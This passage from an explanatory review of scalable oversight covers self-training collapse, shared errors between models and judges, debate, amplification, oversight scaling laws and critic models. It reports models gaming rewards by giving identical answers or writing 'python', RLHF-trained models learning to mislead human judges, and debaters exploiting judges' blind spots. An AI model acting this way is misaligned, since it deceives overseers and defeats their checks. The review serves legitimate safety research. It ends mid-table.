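At first, this worked about as well as training with the answer key. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new competition problems matched that of a model trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept helping. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed that its answers agreed.

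If training could affect each question separately, the model would settle on its most common initial answer to each, and would be wrong only where that answer was wrong. Something close to this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 competition problems. It settled on an answer to each without losing accuracy. With thousands of problems, giving the same answer to every problem became an easier way to earn rewards, as writing "python" did in the arithmetic experiments.

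Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- Stopping early worked, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on all the test sets. A labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find that point.
- Using the starting model's most common answers as a fixed key kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The trained model could no longer change the judge, although any wrong answers in the key would remain there.
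- Training only on the easiest third of DAPO allowed accuracy to keep improving through three passes over the data. The researchers could choose these problems without an answer key by looking for those on which the model's answers agreed most often.

Gains from self-training can slow even when the judge makes no mistakes. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own short programs for transforming text. An exact checker ran each program on examples the model had not seen and kept only the programs that worked. With eight attempts per task, the share of easier tasks the model solved rose 6.4 points after the first round and another 2.3 points after the second. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points.

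However, with 64 attempts per task, the untrained model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs. Training had made successful programs more likely without widening the range of tasks the model could solve. This is a small study by one author.

### Errors that the model and the judge share

A judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. This can happen with a separate judge too, if both models learned from similar data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how often two models err together beyond what their accuracies would predict. In its simplest form, the measure is

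κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Take two models that are each 90% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5.

That value has a large effect on β. The two models are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, which is 55% of each model's errors. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and one model judges the other by accepting only the answers it would have given itself. It then misses 55% of the errors, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. The judge's accuracy on the questions is the same in both cases. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

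Researchers had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after adjusting for the answering models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. If those accuracies also applied to the free-form answers, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's errors and at least 33% of the Llama model's. In this pair, the answering model's similarity to the judge may have affected the share of errors the judge missed more than its strength did.

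Judges may miss more errors as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar errors. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Davidson and colleagues found a similar overlap in two newer models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each was more than 90% accurate on stock-market data, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

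Shared errors limit what a panel of judges can add. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then averaging n verdicts is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. For the nine leading models that were worth only about two independent votes, ρ would be about 0.44. At that correlation, no panel would be worth more than 2.3 independent judges, however many models it contained. A less accurate judge that makes different mistakes could add more than another leading model.

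### People as judges

The best-known evidence about human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually relies on a reward model to score answers. Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training, without being told which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program.

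| Task and source of the reward | β before training | β after training | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: reward model for this task | 0.41 | 0.65 | +6.0 |
| Passages: reward model for general chat | 0.47 | 0.70 | +9.4 |
| Programs: two simple tests | 0.30 | 0.48 | +14.3 |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts on answers about passages were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

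Wen and colleagues calculated β only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase therefore came from wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from the model getting the easy questions right and leaving only the hard ones. When answering questions about passages, the trained models invented or selected evidence more persuasively and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote, even when they failed most of the full set.

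The judges did not seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers instead trained models on the true answers, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, made the errors harder to detect.

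The models were small even for 2024, and none of them was trained directly on the verdicts of the people who later judged them. For programs, the reward was designed to imitate how people check code in a hurry. Wen and colleagues did not vary the judges' skill or the time they had, so the results don't show how much of the increase in β would remain if the judges were experts or had more time.

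## Can debate show the judge errors it would otherwise miss?

Debate can show the judge many errors it would otherwise miss, if an opposing model can find them and the judge can check the objections. It helps much less when the judge holds a fixed false belief, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards that belief.

### How debate narrows a dispute

The people who judged answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments heard only from the model that wrote them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that model an opponent. Their game works as follows:

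1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, which can defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. After a fixed number of statements, the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

The models are allowed to give the same answer, so the game never forces either of them to lie. After training, developers can use the answers without holding the debates.

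The judge hears only a small part of what the models could say. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The dispute is now about whether the passport will arrive in time, so the judge doesn't have to compare other features of the two places, such as their beaches.

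In some debates, each round can halve what is in dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also say how many of them are below 512 and how many are not. The true figures are 97 and 75, so she has to overstate at least one of them to reach 173. Bob points to an overstated half, Alice splits it in two, and they repeat this until, after 10 rounds, they reach a single number that Alice wrongly calls prime. The judge only has to check some additions and that one number.

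Complexity theory makes the argument more general. A judge working alone can settle the questions in P, and a judge that checks a model's solutions can settle those in NP. An opponent's reply extends the range further, and as far as anyone knows, so does each additional exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. One such problem is finding the winner of a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. A novice can do this by watching two perfect players and counting the final score, instead of examining every possible game, which would be infeasible.

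The proof assumes that both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge rules correctly on the final small claim. In practice, debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They think experiments are needed to tell whether this is true in any particular setting.

### When the judge has a fixed false belief

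Suppose the judge in the counting game believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can then win with her false total. At every split, she gives the true count for the half without 91 and adds one to the count for the half with it. Bob has to pursue that half because it contains the only mistake, and the judge accepts Alice's final claim that 91 is prime. A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a truthful Alice by steering towards a real prime that the judge thinks is composite.

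Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, so that 10 rounds of halving lead to a single step, and the judge is wrong about 0.1% of steps. If these errors are random, the final ruling is wrong 0.1% of the time, because the judge rules on only one step and neither debater can predict which steps the judge will get wrong. Without debate, a judge who read all 1,024 steps would wrongly object to at least one of them in 64% of correct arguments.

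If the judge is instead reliably wrong about a fixed 0.1% of steps, and these are scattered evenly across arguments, the probability that an argument contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

A dishonest debater who can find such a step and steer the debate to it therefore has one available in about 64% of arguments. Doubling the length to 2,048 steps adds only one round of debate but raises the share to 87%. Reducing the share to about 1% for 1,024-step arguments would require a judge that is wrong about only one step in 100,000.

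A debater can exploit the judge's false beliefs without knowing them in advance. Training rewards whatever wins, so a model that happens to win by appealing to such a belief can learn to do it again, much as the arithmetic models learned to write "python".

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues found that debate reduced the judge's errors and also concentrated them. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In each debate, one side argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they chose by searching ahead through possible games. The true digit won for 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine false ones for an image to count as a win.

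When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In debate, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

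*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from Irving's group at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tries to make debate safe against systematic human error, which AISI's own safety case for debate had identified as a weak point. The post assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers however he likes on up to a share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions. A chain in which all 1,024 steps are necessary could fail this test, because Bob needs to overrule only one of them. Alice would need some redundancy, such as several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion.

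It is hard to decide which questions to count. A person who is wrong about 0.1% of the questions people normally ask could be wrong about most of the questions trained debaters steer towards. Conversely, a reader of the post objected that the questions that matter to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might overrule every one of them without exceeding his limit. Alice could then prove very little.

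It is also unclear how to choose ε when nobody has the true answers. One suggestion in the discussion below the post is to pay larger teams of experts to spend more time answering a sample of questions carefully. Another is to raise ε until the method stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The discussion acknowledges that this second approach would set the safety margin by how large it can be while still allowing useful progress.

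### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes, because the honest debater may not know where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found this problem when people debated physics questions, and they call such arguments obfuscated.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number known to be the product of two large primes, which nobody has publicly found. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that a factor exists, but can't tell which of the two claims is false without solving a famously hard problem.

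A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe:

1. Start from the answer that the debater has to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, and together they can support almost any conclusion.

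In the 1,024-step example, halving works because the honest debater knows which half contains the flaw. A debater who has to guess in every round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the single flawed step. The dishonest side therefore wins 99.9% of these debates, even though the judge would recognise the flaw at once if shown it.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument. An honest debater may also need a long argument that a single mistake would invalidate, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains one somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater vouching for it and the other doubting it. Accepting such arguments raises the miss rate β, while rejecting them lowers the recognition rate s. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small compared with the computation available in training,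 or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They think no such argument exists for many important decisions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task so that the opponent no longer needs to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

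For example, if Bob knows that one of 1,024 steps is false but not which one, he can give each step a probability of about 99.9% of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is then only about 36%. Alice can beat Bob's estimates only if she knows more than he does about particular steps, and the author of an obfuscated argument doesn't have that knowledge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not much change the probability of the conclusion. Their proof does not cover honest arguments that are unstable. The 1,024-step chain is unstable because if Bob lowers his estimate for every step from 99.99% to 99.9%, the probability of the conclusion falls from 90% to 36%. An argument based on a set of software tests can be stable, because together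 the tests may provide good evidence that a program works even if Bob is unsure what any single test proves.

They also prove that an honest estimator using a similar amount of computation wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects what it can't settle. This is a reasonable trade for training, because a lower s mostly slows learning as long as β is low. But the model would get no reward for correctly answering a question that has no stable argument. Alice needs only one stable argument per question, but nobody has shown how often one exists for the questions that matter most. The proofs also assume that the smallest claims are judged correctly, so they don't address the judge who thinks 91 is prime.

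### Early tests with language models

The first encouraging results with language models came from tasks where the judge lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotes were genuine. Debate helped the judge. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. More capable consultants made the judge less accurate, because it agreed with them more often.

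A debater with access to the story can win by quoting the right passage, so a win is weak evidence about whether debate helps a judge follow reasoning that is too difficult for it. Kenton and colleagues therefore added mathematics, programming, logic and science questions for which the judge had all the information. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

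Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the sides. But consultancy is a weak comparison, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A better comparison is the judge answering alone, which debate clearly beat when it gave the judge access to a hidden text. On the other tasks, debate helped weaker judges only slightly or not at all.

The most relevant result for training comes from debates in which the strong model chose its own answer. When the judge saw only one side, right and wrong choices were equally convincing to it. Debate made it much better at rejecting wrong choices, which lowered β, and slightly worse at accepting right ones, which lowered s by less. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would do better with training, because models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

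### Debate as a source of rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests more directly whether debate improves the labels a training loop would use. A strong model writes an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, decides whether to agree with it. The answerer and critic each make two rounds of statements, and a weaker judge, which can see the whole problem, labels the answer correct or wrong. In the comparison condition, the answering model defends its answer without a critic. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' consultancy, it never has to defend an answer it didn't choose.

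The study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each with a single correct solution. It scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones. The table gives changes in percentage points. It shows the gain from debate over consultancy, and the last three columns compare a judge that sees the answer and the critic's opening statement with one that sees only the answer.

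| Answering model and critic / judge | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1 gain | Change in s | Change in β | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
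| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The study found no gain in the last two, although it could have missed a gain of about three to five points.

For the first two judges, the critic mainly reduced β, the change that matters most for an error floor. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected many correct answers on its own, and the critic made it more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. The higher J would help GRPO, but filtered retraining would benefit only if β grew by a smaller factor than s.

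According to the study, debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections for itself. Neither condition held in the last two rows. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. It seems to have summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the study covered only five pairs of models, the two conditions are a plausible explanation but not an established rule.

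Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing the judge an independent criticism helps, but weak evidence for the theory that debate works by narrowing a dispute over many rounds. The extra computation does not explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where a second model defending its own answer did not reliably help. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic, which reduced the gain in the first row from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

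The researchers did not train any model on these labels, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee a better or more robust model. Other researchers have trained models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training the debaters made judges more accurate. A more accurate judge is a step towards a lower error floor, but showing that the floor has fallen would take many rounds of training on the judge's verdicts.

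### People who expect the model to be right

Human judges may defer to a model even when they have seen the case against its answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with help from GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right for three of the four. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before chatting with it, which resembles a one-round debate.

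Participants who saw both arguments got 73% right, and the other participants got 69%. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, and neither beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's first answer. But the arguments helped on questions the model had got wrong, without clearly reducing accuracy on the rest. This suggests a lower β with little harm to s, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with model judges. The analysis behind this finding was exploratory, however, and in some conversations the model had switched to the correct answer by itself.

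In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The lists did not help, as participants with a list got 73% right and those without one got 74%. The model's answers were again 75% correct. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. More time and outside sources therefore did not remove the tendency to agree with the model, and in some cases seem to have strengthened it.

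Recchia and colleagues also offer a less encouraging explanation for Bowman and colleagues' finding that participants with a model's help did better than either the participants or the model alone. On the MMLU questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This approach works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so it would stop helping as models improve.

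### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A judge can reject a wrong answer without finding the error. This makes its β look low, but critics learn from training which objections succeed. If false objections work as well as true ones, training gives critics little incentive to look for real errors, and they can also learn to get correct answers rejected.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a flawed solution and, separately, whether they could identify the error an expert had marked in it. The solutions were long and covered problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. On one set of graduate-level science questions, several models were about equally good at recognising flawed solutions, but GPT-4o was clearly worse than the others at identifying the flaw. The best model identified the expert's error in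 only 69% of the flawed solutions.

Some of the remaining 31% may reflect disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong. Even when given the correct solution for comparison, a model named the same first error as the expert only 79% of the time. Another model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which adds some uncertainty.

The most relevant test for debate used arguments about whether a program was correct, selected because they reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, an argument might correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong line. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. A debate judge who saw only that the verdict was right would reward these arguments as much as ones that identified the real fault.

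### Which errors stay in the blind spot

In the experiments where debate helped, the judge seems to have ended up missing the errors the critic missed, instead of those it would have missed alone. For the judges in the first three rows of the table, macro-F1 with a critic came within three points of the critic's. The researchers then repeated the first row's experiment with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge. The stronger judge raised macro-F1 from 66.1 to 80.1 without a critic, but only from 84.6 to 84.7 with the critic's opening statement.

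This is an improvement when the critic misses fewer errors than the judge. But the critic was the same model that wrote the answers, and when it made mistakes, it mostly approved wrong answers. The answering model and its critic therefore probably share many of the remaining errors. A critic from a different model family might find some of them, as Goel and colleagues' results on shared errors suggest, but the study did not test this.

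Debate also makes the judge's false beliefs and the length of arguments matter more, because a trained debater can exploit both. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, training concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A forum version of the same work adds that debate has no good method for combining correlated evidence. If ten experiments share one faulty assumption, a judge who examines them separately may count them as ten independent confirmations.

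Reducing the number of errors the judge misses is useful even if further training eventually makes the remaining ones common. With the judge who always accepts ten of the forty wrong answers and accepts correct ones 90% of the time, the error rate after one round of filtering is 15.6%. If debate exposes eight of those ten wrong answers and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 3.6%. Further rounds would still make the other two more common, but they would take about 32 rounds to reach half of the model's answers, compared with about 17 for the original ten. Developers who stopped early would keep most of the benefit, unless the debaters had meanwhile learned to create new errors that the judge misses.

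## Can amplification improve the judge along with the model?

Amplification can improve the judge along with the model if copies of the model help with the judging and don't all make the same mistakes. The judge can fall behind for a while without stopping the model's progress. But before the model stops giving correct answers, the judge has to start rejecting the wrong answers it used to accept.

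### Building hard answers from easy ones

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that are too hard for any person to do or judge alone. Debate gives the model an opponent, whereas amplification gives the person assistants, which are copies of the model in training:

1. A person splits a question into easier subquestions.
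2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The cycle repeats, and the improved copies can handle harder subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use copies of it to answer slightly harder ones. The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

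The combined answer replaces the judge's verdict, because the loop has no other standard of correctness. If the person and the copies reach a wrong answer, the model learns it. Christiano and colleagues expect that many applications would use the combined answers to reward the model instead of training it to imitate them.

The experiments tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model was given a table of where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and had to find an item's position after up to 63 repetitions. A question about 40 repetitions can be split into two questions, the first asking where the item goes after 20 repetitions and the second asking where an item in that position goes after 20 more. On all five tasks, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000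 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine answers, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of solved examples.

However, a program split the questions in place of a person, and it never made a mistake. The answers to the simplest questions, such as where an item moves in a single shuffle, came from outside the model and were always correct. The experiment therefore shows that a model can start from correct simple answers and work up to hard ones that nobody gave it. It doesn't test whether people can split real questions well, or what happens when some of the simple answers are wrong. Even when they were all correct, accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because each combined answer depended on the model getting several other answers right.

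### Errors in twenty parts

Suppose a person wants to know whether 400 pages of company records document an illegal payment, and twenty copies of the model read twenty pages each. If each copy is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of an error somewhere is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The person could instead get three independent attempts at each section and take the majority answer. A section's answer is then wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which happens 0.12% of the time, and the probability of an error in at least one section falls to 2.3%. But voting can't correct a mistake that every attempt makes. If all attempts share an error on 1% of sections, the overall probability of an error is still at least 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%.

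Amplification repeats this process, so the combined answers become the parts of harder questions. Suppose every question has twenty parts and needs all of them to be right. With three-way voting, an initial error rate of 2% rises to 2.3% after one level, then to 3.2%, 5.8% and 18%. An initial rate of 1% falls to 0.6%, then to 0.2% and 0.03%. The error rate grows with each level if it starts above about 1.7% and shrinks if it starts below. With five attempts per part, an initial rate of 2% falls to 0.16% after one level. More attempts don't reduce the shared errors, however. After two levels, an answer depends on 400 original parts, and the probability that at least one contains a shared error is 98%.

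Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for making a group of copies more reliable than its members. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together, each of which behaves destructively on one day in a million. He suggests that a group could reduce this to one day in a billion, because two copies are very unlikely to fail at once. This reasoning does not cover situations that would make every copy fail, which he treats as the separate problem of security amplification. Copies of a language model have the same training, so they are especially likely to share errors.

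The calculation overestimates the error rate for questions whose answers don't depend on every part being right. If the combined answer is still right with one wrong part but not with two, independent errors make it wrong 6% of the time instead of 33%, and the shared errors make it wrong 1.7% of the time instead of 18%. This kind of redundancy makes an argument stable in prover-estimator debate.

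Accumulated error also does less harm if the copies check an answer instead of producing one. Suppose the model submits an argument with twenty steps, each copy checks one step, and the judge rejects the argument if any copy objects. Each copy is wrong 2% of the time, whether its step is sound or flawed. The judge accepts a correct argument only if all twenty copies judge their steps correctly, so s is 67%. It accepts an argument with one flawed step only if the copy checking that step misses the flaw and no other copy raises a false alarm, so β is 1.4%. One round of filtering with this judge would cut the error rate from 40% to 1.3%, compared with 15.6% for the judge in the running example. GRPO would benefit much less from the change of judge, because J is 0.65 for both judges.

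### Using one model to judge the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to judging. In recursive reward modelling, people first train a model on tasks they can evaluate unaided. That model then helps them evaluate a more capable one, which in turn helps them evaluate the next. To train a model that writes novels, for example, people could use assistants that do easier tasks, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing how the characters develop.

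The method relies on outputs being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but expect it to hold if the model must also explain its answer.

The assistants must also cover every aspect of the task, because training can push any unchecked aspect in an undesirable direction. In the company records, a payment on page 12 might be illegal only because of a contract on page 390. Each copy could correctly report that its own section contains no violation, and the combined answer would still be wrong. Adding more copies or votes would not help. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out. They also suggest judging the division by its real-world results.

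One assistant's mistakes may lead to larger mistakes in the next model, or training may be able to dampen them. If the mistakes stay bounded, the reliability of each model in the chain gives us reason to trust the next, much as a proof by induction extends a result from one number to the next.

### How many steps should a chain have?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it, and use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer wins with probability

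1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. If D is 400, the overseer wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Engels and colleagues distinguish a model's skill at one game from its general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They assume that skill is flat among models too weak to play the game, then rises linearly with general ability until more ability no longer helps. Models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, and their results roughly followed this pattern.

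The researchers then had language models play four games that resemble oversight. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success, with the best number of steps, against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a hidden hostile role | 13.5% |
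| Backdoor code | Spot a program with a planted flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge that guesses would win half the time. The backdoor estimate seems pessimistic, because in the games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers did not win clearly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to detect, so this game provides no evidence that β rises with the model's strength.

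In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability between each overseer and the model it oversees, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed. Whether more steps help depends mainly on whether the overseer or the overseen model has the advantage when their general ability is equal.

Suppose the overseer then has a 400-point advantage, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side. Overseeing a model 800 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time in one step, 25% in two steps and 33% in four, but slightly less often in five. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time, and extra steps lower the success rate. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of gaps. For games that strongly favour the overseer, their formula gives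 a best step size of about 174 points.

Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although an overseer that misses one kind of error could approve a model that misses it too. The researchers acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors accumulate or shrink. They also told the models to act as adversaries rather than training them against their overseers. Training would give a model many chances to learn which mistakes its overseer misses, so real chains might do worse than these estimates.

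### Critics that help people judge

Experiments with written criticism test a single step of amplification, in which a model points out possible errors and a person assesses them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people noticed more flaws in answers when a model suggested some. People used many of the suggestions, edited only 15.3% of the ones they used, and took about as long as before. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but people also found more of the serious ones. They also rated answers lower, which would reduce β but might also reduce s if they became too harsh on good answers.

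McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the critic trained on these rankings. Because the programmers knew about at least one real bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained on unaltered code performed worse.

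CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. An unaided judge had accepted these errors, so the critic evidently exposed part of the judge's blind spot.

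But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques found more real bugs and more imaginary ones, so lowering β made s somewhat worse. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. Inserted bugs are also limited as ground truth, because they include only mistakes that a programmer can think of, and a stronger model may make others.

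Another possibility is to critique the critiques. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They first tested this with people only, using 64 multiple-choice questions for each task. On school mathematics, people working alone were right 66% of the time. Those who compared two earlier answers were right 83% of the time, and two further levels of critique raised this to 91% and 94%. Much of the gain came from the extra attempts, since a majority vote among seven independent answers reached 86% with about as much work as the last level.

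People gained less from the later levels when a model wrote the answers and critiques. The table shows the share of harder questions that people answered correctly. The models did better than people on these questions.

| Questions and model | Person alone | With two model answers | With critiques added | With critiques of critiques added | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 46.1% |
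| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 52.3% |

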